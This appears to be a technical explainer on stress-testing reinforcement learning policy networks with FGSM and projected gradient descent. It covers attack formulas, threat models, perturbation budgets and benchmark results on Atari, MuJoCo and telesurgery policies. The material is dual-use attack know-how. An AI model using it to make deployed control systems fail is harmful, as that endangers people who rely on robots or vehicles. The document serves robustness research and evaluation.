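# Testing policy networks with projected gradient descent: what the attack shows and what it misses

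## Policy networks, white-box access and how PGD works

A policy network is a neural network that takes an observation and outputs an action, or a probability for each possible action. Such networks play video games, drive simulated cars and, in laboratories, move surgical robots. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way for someone who knows a network's weights to search for small changes to an observation that make the network fail. The attack was developed on image classifiers, which label each picture separately. A policy's action, however, changes the observation it gets next, and this causes most of the difficulties in testing policies with PGD.

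### Episodes, actions and returns

*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) introduces the vocabulary with the example of a spaceship that has to land on a planet. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which consists of the ship's position, angle and angular velocity, and whether its landing legs touch the ground. The agent then picks an action, which is to fire the main engine, the left thruster or the right thruster, or to do nothing. The environment, here a simulator, moves the ship accordingly and returns the next observation and a reward, a number that goes up for landing in the target area. One run from start to finish is an episode.

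The return is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the return is the final score. Training adjusts the weights to increase the expected return, and an attacker tries to reduce it.

The state is the full description of the environment, while an observation may be only part of the state or a camera's view of it. In many benchmarks the two are identical and papers use one symbol for both, which causes confusion only when someone changes the observation without changing the state.

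The spaceship has four discrete actions. A deep Q-network (DQN), a common kind of policy for such tasks, estimates the return that would follow from each action, called its Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest. Other training methods produce policies that output a probability for each action. Robots usually need continuous actions. The surgical policies that Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, for example, output values for seven joints of a robot arm, from the yaw of the arm to the opening of the jaw. A perturbation has no effect on a discrete choice until it pushes a different action into first place, but it nearly always shifts a continuous output a little, and whether that shift does any harm depends on the task.

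### Adversarial examples and white-box access

A deployed policy's weights stay fixed after training, so an attacker who cannot rewrite them has to work at run time, through what the policy observes. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this an evasion attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They distinguish it from a poisoning attack, which corrupts training. The altered input in an evasion attack is an adversarial example, which stays close to the original by some measure of distance but changes the model's output in the way the attacker wants.

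Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack broadly, as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. PGD needs less than this: the weights and the ability to compute gradients through the network. That is still a strong assumption about a real attacker, usually made to test a system against the worst case. Someone testing their own policy already has this access.

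The altered observation must stay close to the original, which usually means within the ε-ball in the ℓ∞ norm, the set of all observations in which no single value differs from the true one by more than ε. This ball is shaped like a box. With two inputs it is a square of side 2ε centred on the true observation, and with a camera image it has one dimension for every pixel value. How large a given ε is depends on the scale of the inputs. For pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ε of 1/255 is one brightness level of an 8-bit image. For simulated robots, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) normalises the state values before applying ε.

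### From one gradient step to PGD

An attack holds the weights fixed and computes how a loss changes when the input changes, whereas training computes how a loss changes when the weights change. The attack's gradient has one number for each input value, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The attacker chooses the loss so that a high value means a bad decision. A simple choice is −log π(a\*|o′), where a\* is the action the policy picks on the clean observation and o′ is the altered observation. This loss treats a\* as the right answer and grows as o′ makes a\* less probable.

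The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, makes a single move:

o′ = o + ε · sign(∇ₒ L(θ, o, a\*))

Here o is the true observation, θ the fixed weights, L the loss and ∇ₒ L its gradient with respect to the observation. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, or with 0 where the entry is zero. Each input with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

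For a linear function, keeping only the signs of the gradient and discarding the sizes is exactly right. If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, each input adds its weight times its change. The cap ε applies to each input separately, so moving one input less doesn't let another move more, and the largest total change comes from moving every input by the full ε. That change is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output moves by εmn, so the effect grows with n even when the cap stays the same. A typical Atari policy takes four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so in a linear model with weights of average size 1, a cap of 0.001 could shift the output by 28.

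Real networks are only roughly linear, and the roughness is where FGSM loses strength. The gradient at o may be a poor guide to the loss at the far corner of the box. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that later work showed FGSM to underestimate how vulnerable a network is in the worst case. PGD takes many small steps and computes a new gradient at each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with the symbols used above, the update is:

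oᵏ⁺¹ = Π( oᵏ + α · sign(∇ₒ L(θ, oᵏ, a\*)) )

The index k counts the steps of the search, all of which happen within one time step of the episode. The step size α is usually smaller than ε. The projection Π returns any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For the ℓ∞ box, this means clipping each value to within ε of its true value. For images, a second clip keeps pixels in their legal range. The box stays centred on the original o throughout. If it moved along with oᵏ, the search could move α further from o at every step and end up more than ε away.

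The search starts at o itself or at a random point in the box. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack climbs the loss; Mądry and colleagues describe this equivalently as descent on the negative of the loss. They also claim that PGD is about as strong as any attack using only gradients can be.

### A two-input example

Take a policy with two actions, A and B, and two inputs, x and y. It chooses A whenever the margin

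2x − y − 0.5

is positive, and B when it is negative. At the observation (0.5, 0.2) the margin is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the policy chooses A.

The attacker wants to lower the margin, so the loss is the negative of the margin. The gradient of this loss is (−2, +1) and its signs are (−1, +1), so FGSM lowers x and raises y. With ε = 0.12, it gives (0.38, 0.32). The new margin is 0.76 − 0.32 − 0.5 = −0.06, and the policy now chooses B. Lowering x reduced the margin by 0.24 and raising y reduced it by another 0.12. The total reduction, 0.36, is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (2 + 1). Any budget above 0.1 is therefore enough to flip this decision, and no attack with a budget below 0.1 can flip it.

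PGD with a step size of 0.05 reaches the same corner more slowly:

| Step | Point before projection | Point after projection | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | (0.50, 0.20) | 0.30 |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.25) | (0.45, 0.25) | 0.15 |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.30) | 0.00 |
| 3 | (0.35, 0.35) | (0.38, 0.32) | −0.06 |

The third step overshoots the box, the projection pulls it back, and further steps change nothing. PGD does no better than FGSM here because the margin is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere. On a curved function, the signs of the gradient could change between steps, and PGD would change direction accordingly.

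Random noise is much weaker than the attack. If both inputs receive noise drawn uniformly from the same range, ±0.12, the decision flips in only one draw out of 64, because the noise has to land in a small corner of the square of possible noise values. With thousands of inputs, that corner shrinks to almost nothing, so a policy can withstand random noise and still fail under an attack of the same size.

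### The closed loop

On a policy, the search runs inside the episode. One time step goes like this:

1. The environment is in a true state sₜ and sends out an observation oₜ.
2. PGD starts from oₜ, takes its steps, and returns an altered observation inside the box around oₜ.
3. The policy receives the altered observation and outputs an action aₜ.
4. The environment applies aₜ to the true state sₜ, gives the reward, and moves on to sₜ₊₁.

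*Gymnasium* (2024) describes a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments, in which a single "step" method executes an action and is the only way to move the simulation forward. The attack adds a small amount of code between the observation that one call to "step" returns and the action that the next call executes.

Step 4 matters because the attacker never directly changes the true state or the reward. Any loss therefore comes from the agent choosing a poor action, as Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. Suppose the spaceship's altitude reading is slightly too high. The agent fires its engine late, so the ship is lower and faster at the next time step. PGD then starts again from this new true altitude. The effects of the perturbations add up over time, although the perturbations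 themselves do not, since each must lie within ε of the current observation.

Zhang and colleagues formalized this loop and built a three-state toy environment to show how badly an agent can perform under attack. Their attacker shows the agent state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3. Under this attack, the policy that is optimal without an attacker collects no reward. A random policy still collects some, because it ignores its observations. They also showed that a fixed policy and a fixed attack together behave like one ordinary policy, so a tester can measure the return under attack in the usual way, by running episodes and averaging. That average applies only to the attack tested, and the worst-case return (the lowest expected return that any permitted attacker can force) may be lower.

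In their telesurgery experiments, Jin and colleagues run the same loop on a physical robot. The attacker alters the video stream in transit. PGD computes a new perturbation for each camera image, and the policy, with its weights fixed, receives the altered image along with unaltered readings of the robot's joints. Their version uses the raw gradient, whereas the formula above uses its sign. Because the actions are continuous, their basic loss is the squared distance between the policy's action on the altered image and its action on the clean one.

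### How the method came to policies

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to attack trained policies at test time with adversarial examples. They used FGSM, which takes little compute, and accepted that it would miss some successful attacks. Frames of Pong don't come with a correct action, unlike the labelled pictures used to test an image classifier, so the researchers assumed that the policy plays well and computed the cross-entropy loss against its own highest-weighted action.

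A DQN policy takes the action with the highest Q-value. A tiny change in the input usually leaves that choice unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. To get a useful gradient, Huang and colleagues passed the Q-values through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that vary smoothly with the input. They used the softmax only to build the attack, and during play the policy still took the action with the highest Q-value.

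They tested four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). TRPO and A3C train policies with probabilistic outputs. For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and attacked at most three of the best. Each reported return is an average over ten episodes.

In many cases a budget of ε = 0.001, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, cut the return by half or more. Policies trained with DQN were affected more than the others, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The networks are strikingly sensitive, since this budget is only about a quarter of one 8-bit brightness level. But converting the attacked frames to ordinary image files would erase a change this small, so the attacker would have to alter the image after it has become floating-point numbers, which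 is a strong assumption about the attacker's access.

The group also tried budgets that limit the total change instead of the change per pixel. Attacks under these budgets did the most damage for the same nominal ε, by changing a few pixels a lot. In one Pong frame, the best of these perturbations added a fake ball below the real one.

These experiments showed that the weakness exists across games and training methods. They could not measure how severe it is, because a single gradient step gives only a lower bound on the damage, and some pairings of game and training method had only one policy good enough to attack.

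Stronger versions soon followed. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, credit Pattanaik and colleagues with bringing PGD to reinforcement learning in 2018. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, combined the loss from the Atari study with PGD under the name Max_PGD, one of several losses he compared. Zhang and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD at ε = 1/255 against DQN agents over 50 episodes per game. The average score fell from +21, the best possible, to −21, the worst, in Pong, and from 34 to 0 in Freeway. Their ε was about four times the 0.001 used in the earlier study, so we can't tell from comparing the two how much of the damage came from the extra steps. The library that Mohan and colleagues released includes both FGSM and PGD as standard components that a tester places between the environment and the policy.

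## Why PGD is accepted as the baseline attack

Two claims support PGD's place as the baseline. The first is that following the gradient does far more damage than adding noise of the same size. A short mathematical argument supports this, as do most tests on policies. The second is that repeated small steps find inputs about as harmful as any that a gradient-based search can find. The evidence for this comes from image classifiers and concerns single decisions, whereas someone testing a policy cares about the return.

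### Gradients against random noise

In a linear margin with n inputs and weights of equal size m, a move along the sign of the gradient produces the shift of εmn that Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out. Now add uniform noise between −ε and ε to each input instead. The noise has a mean of zero, so the contributions largely cancel. Each contribution has variance m²ε²/3, and the variances of independent contributions add up, so the typical shift (the standard deviation) is εm√(n/3). The ratio of the two shifts is:

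εmn / (εm√(n/3)) = √(3n)

A four-frame Atari policy has 28,224 inputs, and a step in the gradient direction shifts its margin about 290 times as far as typical noise. The factor is about 145 for a single frame and only about 5 for LunarLander, a benchmark spaceship task with eight inputs.

Equal weights are the best case for the attacker. In general, the factor is √3 times the sum of the absolute weights, divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. With four frames, it drops to about 230 if the weights follow a bell curve, and to 1.7 if one pixel has all the weight.

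Real networks are not linear, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar result for classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly. With d inputs and perturbations measured by straight-line distance, a step in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest harmful step to change the label. Some attackers can search only within a random subspace, which is a small set of randomly chosen directions and their combinations. If the subspace has a hundredth of the full dimension, they need a step only about ten times as long as the shortest one, so even partial control over the direction helps a lot. These estimates matched measurements on image classifiers well. However, the curvature the theorem allows shrinks as d grows.

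On an actual policy, the gap is smaller than the linear calculation predicts, but still large. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, attacked an A3C agent playing Pong from single frames of 42 × 42 pixels, for which √(3n) is about 73. Uniform noise of up to 0.02 per pixel did little, and noise of up to 0.05 did severe damage, while FGSM worked at 0.001. Noise had to be roughly 20 to 50 times larger to do serious harm. The comparison is rough because their noise was never negative, so it also brightened the frame. They also plotted which action the policy chose at points around one frame, and found many small regions instead of the two large ones a flat boundary would give. This may partly explain why noise did better than the linear calculation predicts.

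Some agents fail under random noise alone. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that small uniform noise significantly hurt Atari agents. The paper's explanation is that Atari frames contain none of the noise or lighting changes of natural images, so agents overfit to clean pictures. To deal with this, the paper trained its agents on noisy frames before attacking them. Wang, by contrast, found that Atari policies trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common training method) withstood random perturbations, while adversarial ones almost disabled them. The effect of noise evidently depends on the agent, so a tester needs a noise run at the same ε before attributing an attack's damage to the gradient.

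Training on random noise does not reliably protect against gradient-based attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a digit classifier's error rate under FGSM was 89.4% after ordinary training, 90.4% after training with uniform noise, and 17.9% after training on FGSM examples. Kos and Song's Pong agent resisted some levels of FGSM after retraining on sufficiently strong noise, but they cautioned that it might still be vulnerable to stronger, slower attacks, which they did not test.

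### The case that PGD is close to the best gradient attack

Mądry and colleagues arrived at PGD by writing robust training as a single problem with two parts:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input with correct label y, S is the set of allowed perturbations, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the perturbation δ with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights θ to keep that loss low. If the inner maximum is small, no allowed perturbation does much harm, including those from attacks not yet invented. Testing a fixed policy involves only the inner problem.

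The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks, so a search that climbs from one starting point may end on a low one. Earlier researchers had concluded that the inner problem was intractable and used a linear approximation instead, which leads to FGSM. To see how much the separate peaks mattered in practice, Mądry and colleagues took five images each from the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ε-ball and ran each search until the loss stopped rising. They did this for a normally trained network and for an adversarially trained one, meaning one trained on attacked inputs.

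For each image and network, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The end points lay about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss dipped along the line between any two of them, so the runs had found many different local maxima. These had nearly the same loss, so it hardly mattered which one a run reached.

From this they conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, would find significantly better maxima than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every other first-order attack, so they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They compared the idea to modern cryptography, where security is required only against opponents with limited computing power. The conjecture generalizes from the clustering observed on ten images, and they acknowledged that isolated,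 much higher maxima might exist that their runs had not found.

A single short run of PGD can miss adversarial examples that a longer search finds. In the same paper, the adversarially trained MNIST network classified 93.2% of test images correctly under one 40-step run per image, but only 89.3% under 100 steps and 20 restarts. Restarts may have helped, even though they reach similar losses, because small differences in loss can decide the outcome for an image close to the decision boundary.

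A public contest then tested the conjecture further. *MNIST challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) released the weights of a similar network and ranked the white-box attacks that other researchers sent in. Attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.3.

| Attack | Date of entry | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | November 2017 | 92.52% |
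| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| PGD with a different choice of starting points | February 2020 | 88.13% |
| Best entry before the contest closed in 2022 | August 2021 | 88.00% |

Nearly four years of work attacking this one network lowered its measured accuracy by 1.6 percentage points more than PGD with restarts had, and most of that improvement came from a version of PGD. This is good support for the conjecture. However, a single run of PGD would have overstated the network's accuracy by 4.5 points, so the conjecture applies only when PGD is run thoroughly.

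The contest network was also a favourable case for PGD because its gradients were informative. On some other defended networks, PGD fails even though harmful inputs exist, which is called gradient masking. Many researchers now test image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks. Mądry and colleagues did not test any policies, so their experiments give no direct evidence of similar clustering in policy networks. It is plausible for many Atari policies, which are convolutional networks like the ones they studied.

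### PGD on undefended Atari agents

PGD is highly effective against policies trained without any defence. Zhang and colleagues used it to attack DQN agents at an ε of 1/255. In Pong and Freeway, the agents got the lowest possible score in all 50 episodes, with the Pong agent losing every point. In BankHeist, the average score fell from 1,308 to 56, a loss of 96%.

The attack behind these numbers started from the clean frame and took ten steps of size ε/10, with no restarts. With steps that small, a pixel can reach the edge of its allowed range only if its gradient keeps the same sign through all ten steps, so the search probably left part of the budget unused. The results include no random-noise run for these DQN agents. But noise about five times as large as this budget barely affected Kos and Song's A3C Pong agent, so noise is unlikely to explain a total collapse.

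These results are strong evidence that undefended policies are fragile, but weaker evidence that PGD is better than other attacks. Once an agent's score is at its minimum, a stronger attack cannot lower it further, so testers can only tell a good attack from a mediocre one if the agent has some resistance. Wang compared three adversarial attacks on PPO agents, and all three disabled the standard policies. After adversarial training, the attacks still did about equally well in Boxing, a simple game. In SpaceInvaders, which is harder, the attack Wang designed to target the return produced much lower scores than the other two.

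### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack and a failed one do not carry the same weight as evidence. Write V(π, ν) for the expected return of policy π under attack ν. The worst-case return is the minimum of V(π, ν) over all permitted attacks, and PGD is one of them, so:

worst-case return ≤ V(π, PGD)

The return under a PGD attack is an upper bound on the worst-case return. If PGD brings the return down to zero, the worst case is zero or lower, and no later experiment can change that. If a policy keeps its full return under PGD, the policy might be robust or the attack might have been weak. Running more attacks and keeping the lowest result can tighten the bound, but only a certificate, a mathematical proof covering all permitted perturbations, can give a lower bound. The measured return is an average over a limited number of episodes, so the upper bound has sampling error.

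Zhang and colleagues tested an undefended PPO agent in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. The agent scored 4,620 without an attack and 4,480 under random noise. A gradient search that pushed each action as far as possible from its clean value lowered the score only to 4,469, so the agent would have looked robust if this had been the only attack. The researchers then trained a critic, a network that estimates future return, and used its gradient to steer the perturbations towards actions with low estimated return. This attack lowered the same agent's score to 914 with the same budget.

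### One decision against a whole episode

In Walker2d, the first attack did badly because it optimized the wrong quantity, so more steps or restarts might not have helped. The conjecture about PGD doesn't cover this kind of failure, because it concerns only the highest value of a given loss at a given input, not whether a high loss means a low return.

A small invented example makes the difference concrete. An agent chooses between right, wait and left, which lead to returns of 10, 9 and 0. On the clean observation it picks right, and the attacker maximises −log π(right|o′). Suppose that two altered observations within the budget stand out:

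| Altered observation | Probability of right | Probability of wait | Probability of left | Loss | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| Q | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.95 |

A perfect optimiser picks P over Q because P has the higher loss. But the agent loses only one point out of ten under P, while Q ruins the episode. The loss measures only how improbable the original action has become, not how harmful its replacement is.

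Even a loss that ranked the immediate consequences correctly could miss what happens later. Zhang and colleagues derived an equation for the worst-case return V of a fixed policy from each state s:

V(s) = min over ŝ ∈ B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

B(s) is the set of observations that the attacker may show in state s. The policy acts on the false observation ŝ, while the environment moves from the true state s to s′ with probability p and gives the reward R. The important term is V(s′), the worst-case return from the next state onwards, because it means the best perturbation may not reduce the agent's reward immediately but may lead it to a state where a later perturbation can do great harm. The loss −log π(a\*|o′) has no term for future return. The researchers also proved that finding the best attacker is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the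 attacker's action is the observation it shows and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Learned attackers, which are policies trained to perturb observations, build on this result.

Kos and Song showed that timing alone can change how much damage an attack does. They used FGSM at ε = 0.001, first on every tenth frame, about 125 times per episode, which was not particularly effective. The attack did far more damage, with about 120 attacked frames per episode, when they used it only when the agent's own value estimate was high, meaning that the agent was close to scoring. Both attacks perturbed each frame the same way, so measuring their strength on individual decisions would not have revealed the difference.

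### PGD in a 2026 benchmark

PGD is still a standard choice for testing policies. RoAd-RL, a library from Mohan and colleagues, includes FGSM, PGD and a third gradient attack, JSMA (the Jacobian-based saliency map attack), which changes only the few inputs with the most influence on the output. Its benchmark covers LunarLander and Highway, a simulated driving task with 25 inputs. The team trained three agents on each task, one each with DQN, PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic, a method for continuous actions). Combined with the attacks and a range of defences, these agents made 192 configurations and 115,200 episodes.

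They measured the return at five budgets from 0 to 0.05, took the area under the resulting curve, and divided it by the area for the same agent without an attack. A score of 1 means no damage, and lower scores mean more. Without defences, the scores were:

| Task | Agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
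| LunarLander | SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| Highway | DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Highway | PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway | SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

PGD was the strongest attack on only one of the six agents, the SAC agent in LunarLander, where it led by a wide margin and produced the lowest score in the table, 0.590. On the DQN agent in the same task, FGSM did more damage than PGD. Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single step is enough to cross the agent's sensitive decision boundaries. That would explain a tie, but not why FGSM did more damage. The default settings may be part of the reason. The library's PGD takes ten steps of ε/10, like the attack on the Atari agents, so it can fall short of the corner of the box that FGSM reaches in one step. PGD may also have found higher losses that led to less harmful actions, as in the invented example.

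The PPO agent in LunarLander earned higher returns under attack than without one. It played poorly to begin with, with a best average of 122.5 over 200 training episodes, compared with 273.4 for DQN. Pushing a poor policy away from its preferred action can improve its play, so Mohan and colleagues warn against reading these scores as robustness. The PPO agent in Highway scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, including two defences that badly hurt the SAC agent's performance on the same task. The simplest explanation would be that the PPO agent does much the same thing whatever it observes. Observation attacks can't hurt such a policy, but it would be of little use on a real road.

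The linear calculation gives gradients only about a fivefold advantage over noise in LunarLander and a ninefold advantage in Highway, because both have so few inputs. The benchmark doesn't include a random-noise attack, so it is hard to say how much of the DQN agent's loss, for example, came from the direction of the perturbations and how much from their size.

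## Choosing the threat model

The results so far mostly concern an attacker who knows the policy's weights, can change every observed value by up to ε at every time step, and wants to lower the return. These assumptions form a threat model. A policy that passes under one threat model can fail under another, so before running PGD a tester has to decide what the attacker knows, what they want, and what they can change, when, and by how much.

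### The state-adversarial decision process

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, transition probabilities p and a discount factor γ. Zhang and colleagues added one element, B, to get the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP):

(S, A, B, R, p, γ)

B gives the set of permitted observations B(s) for each state s, and the attacker is a function ν that picks one of them. A time step then consists of two random draws, first of the action and then of the next state:

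aₜ ~ π(· | ν(sₜ))

sₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | sₜ, aₜ)

Only the first draw uses the false state ν(sₜ), as in the attack loop described earlier. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that drives into a wall because its GPS reading is slightly off and it plans a route that would be safe from the reported position.

Without B, the attacker could show the agent anything, and finding the worst case would be trivial. In experiments, B(s) is usually the ε-ball, but the definition allows any set, such as the errors a particular sensor can make.

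The definition also assumes that the attacker's choice depends only on the current state. This is true of ordinary PGD, but some attackers also need to remember earlier steps. An attacker limited to 50 attacks per episode has to keep count, and one who wants to show the agent false observations that are consistent over time has to remember what they have already shown it.

### What the attacker knows

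An attacker using PGD needs to know the network's weights and how each observation is processed before it reaches the network. An Atari agent typically shrinks each frame to 84 × 84 pixels and rescales the brightness to between 0 and 1. An attacker who alters the shrunken frame can use the network's gradient directly, but one who alters the original frame has to compute gradients through the shrinking as well.

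A defence that cleans up observations before they reach the policy is also part of this path. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows every defence in use. This is the right assumption for a worst-case test, because otherwise a good result may only mean that the attacker didn't know about the defence.

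Some attacks also use a critic. Training often produces one, but a deployed policy doesn't need it, so an attacker who steals the weights may not get the critic with them. Access to the original critic is a less important assumption than it may seem, however. Zhang and colleagues point out that many training methods, including PPO, learn only the value of a state, V(s), and not the value of an action, Q(s, a). Minimising V over the altered observation finds an observation that looks like a bad situation, but it won't necessarily lead to a bad action. Against their Walker2d agent, an attack of this kind using the agent's own critic lowered the score only from 4,620 to 4,589. The attack that lowered it to 914 used a separately trained critic.

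Knowledge of the environment's dynamics matters only to attackers who plan ahead. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who knows the policy but not the dynamics, and who can observe the states, actions and rewards. A step-by-step PGD attack needs even less information.

### Observations, actions and surroundings

An attacker could also change the policy's chosen action instead of its observations, for example by tampering with the commands sent to a robot's motors. Sun, Zheng and colleagues treat both attacks as replacing the policy with a worse one. Showing the agent ŝ in state s makes it follow π(·|ŝ) instead of π(·|s). An observation attacker can therefore only cause actions that the policy would take for some observation in B(s), while an action attacker can impose actions that the policy would never choose.

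*A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* (Liu, Lee and Sarkar, 2024) compared perturbations to observations with perturbations to actions on five simulated robots and five training algorithms. The first tests used simple additive noise, with budgets from 25% to 200% of the size of the observation or action. Up to 50%, observation noise did about as much damage as action noise, and more on three of the robots. Beyond that, the damage from observation noise levelled off, while the damage from action noise kept growing. Much of this growth came from one four-legged robot, Ant.

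Arithmetic may explain some of the difference. One strategy subtracts a percentage of the action from it, which cancels the action at 100% and reverses it at 200%. By contrast, even a very inaccurate observation still produces an action that the policy itself can output. The exact crossing point means little, because 50% of an observation and 50% of an action are not comparable.

Gradient-based attacks produced a different pattern. At large budgets, FGSM and PGD on observations did roughly as much damage as a similar attack on actions. But agents trained with SAC, which had been among the most robust to noise, lost much of their return under even small gradient-based changes to their actions. Robustness to attacks on observations is little evidence of robustness to attacks on actions, or the reverse, so a tester concerned about both has to test both.

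Changes to the environment need a different threat model. If a robot's load or the friction of the floor changes, the agent still sees the true state, but the transition probabilities p are different. Physical patches and hostile opponents also change the scene itself, so a small ε-ball around the observation describes them poorly.

### What a budget means in physical units

A budget such as ε = 0.075 means nothing until we know what it applies to. For simulated robots in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, the usual budgets are 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.15 for HalfCheetah. They apply to normalised states, from each value of which the software has subtracted the mean before dividing by the standard deviation. Hopper's budget is therefore 0.075 standard deviations of each value. Converting it into physical units takes the standard deviations, for which the following table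 uses invented but plausible numbers:

| Quantity | Standard deviation | ε = 0.075 on normalised values | ε = 0.075 on raw values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.2 rad | 0.015 rad (0.9°) | 0.075 rad (4.3°) |
| Joint velocity | 2 rad/s | 0.15 rad/s | 0.075 rad/s |

Applying the same ε to raw values would make the angle budget five times as large and the velocity budget half as large. The normalization means and standard deviations come from the states each agent visited during training, so two agents with the same nominal ε can face different physical budgets. A careful tester publishes the standard deviations or uses the same set for all agents.

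Budgets also vary a lot between tasks. Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 1.5 standard deviations for Reacher, a simple robot arm, which is thirty times their budget for Walker2d and hard to call a small sensor error.

For images, the natural unit is the grey level, and the common Atari budget of 1/255 equals one level. Sun, Zheng and colleagues used much smaller budgets, such as an ε of 0.0002, about a twentieth of a level, against a DQN agent in Pong. Random noise of that size left the agent's score at 21, the maximum, while their learned attacker reduced it to −21, the minimum.

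With a budget of a twentieth of a grey level, a pixel at level 120 can move to at most 120.05, which rounds back to 120 when the frame becomes an ordinary 8-bit image. The budget of 0.001 in the first Atari experiments disappears in the same way, because rounding erases any change of less than half a level. Eleven of the thirteen Atari budgets in the main comparison are below that limit. To use them, an attacker needs write access to the network's input tensor, the array of numbers it receives. Someone with that access could usually replace the whole input, and would have little reason to make such small changes. Results at these budgets show how sensitive the network is, but they don't describe a plausible attack. To model an attacker who alters stored images, a tester can round each altered frame to whole levels before the policy sees it. At ε = 1/255, this leaves three options for each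 pixel: one level down, no change, or one level up.

### Other norms, and budgets that vary by state

The usual alternative to the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ₂ norm, which limits the straight-line length of the whole perturbation. Budgets in the two norms are hard to compare. An ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 on the 28,224 values of a four-frame Atari input allows an ℓ₂ length of up to √28,224 / 255, or about 0.66. But an attacker with an ℓ₂ budget of 0.66 could change a single pixel by 168 grey levels. The ℓ∞ norm suits small errors that affect every reading, while the ℓ₂ norm suits an attacker who can concentrate the change.

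A budget that stays the same throughout an episode can be too harsh in some states and too weak in others. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a narrow bridge. In open terrain, an agent can lose almost all of its sensor information and still recover. On the bridge, the same loss makes crossing virtually impossible, however well the agent has trained. They propose attacks whose strength depends on the state, under the condition

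Q(attacked) ≥ Q(worst) + α · (Q(clean) − Q(worst))

Each Q is the return the best policy for that situation could achieve. If the clean return is 10, the worst-case return is 2 and α is 0.3, the attack must still allow a return of at least 4.4.

They designed this for training, where an agent learns nothing from an impossible task. It is less suitable for comparing finished policies, because the attack strength depends on a learned estimate of the return, which will differ between labs. The bridge example still matters for testing, because if an attack removes information that any policy would need, a collapse in the return shows that the budget was too large for the task and not that this policy is unusually fragile.

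### Frames already in the agent's memory

Many policies receive several recent frames at once, because a single frame doesn't show which way things are moving. With four frames, the input at time t is frames t−3 to t, and the agent has already stored the first three when frame t arrives.

Running PGD on all four frames as one input would give frame t a new perturbation in each of the four successive inputs that contain it, which means rewriting the agent's memory. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) considers this unrealistic and allows the attacker only to read the memory, arguing that anyone who could rewrite it could replace its contents outright and would not need adversarial perturbations.

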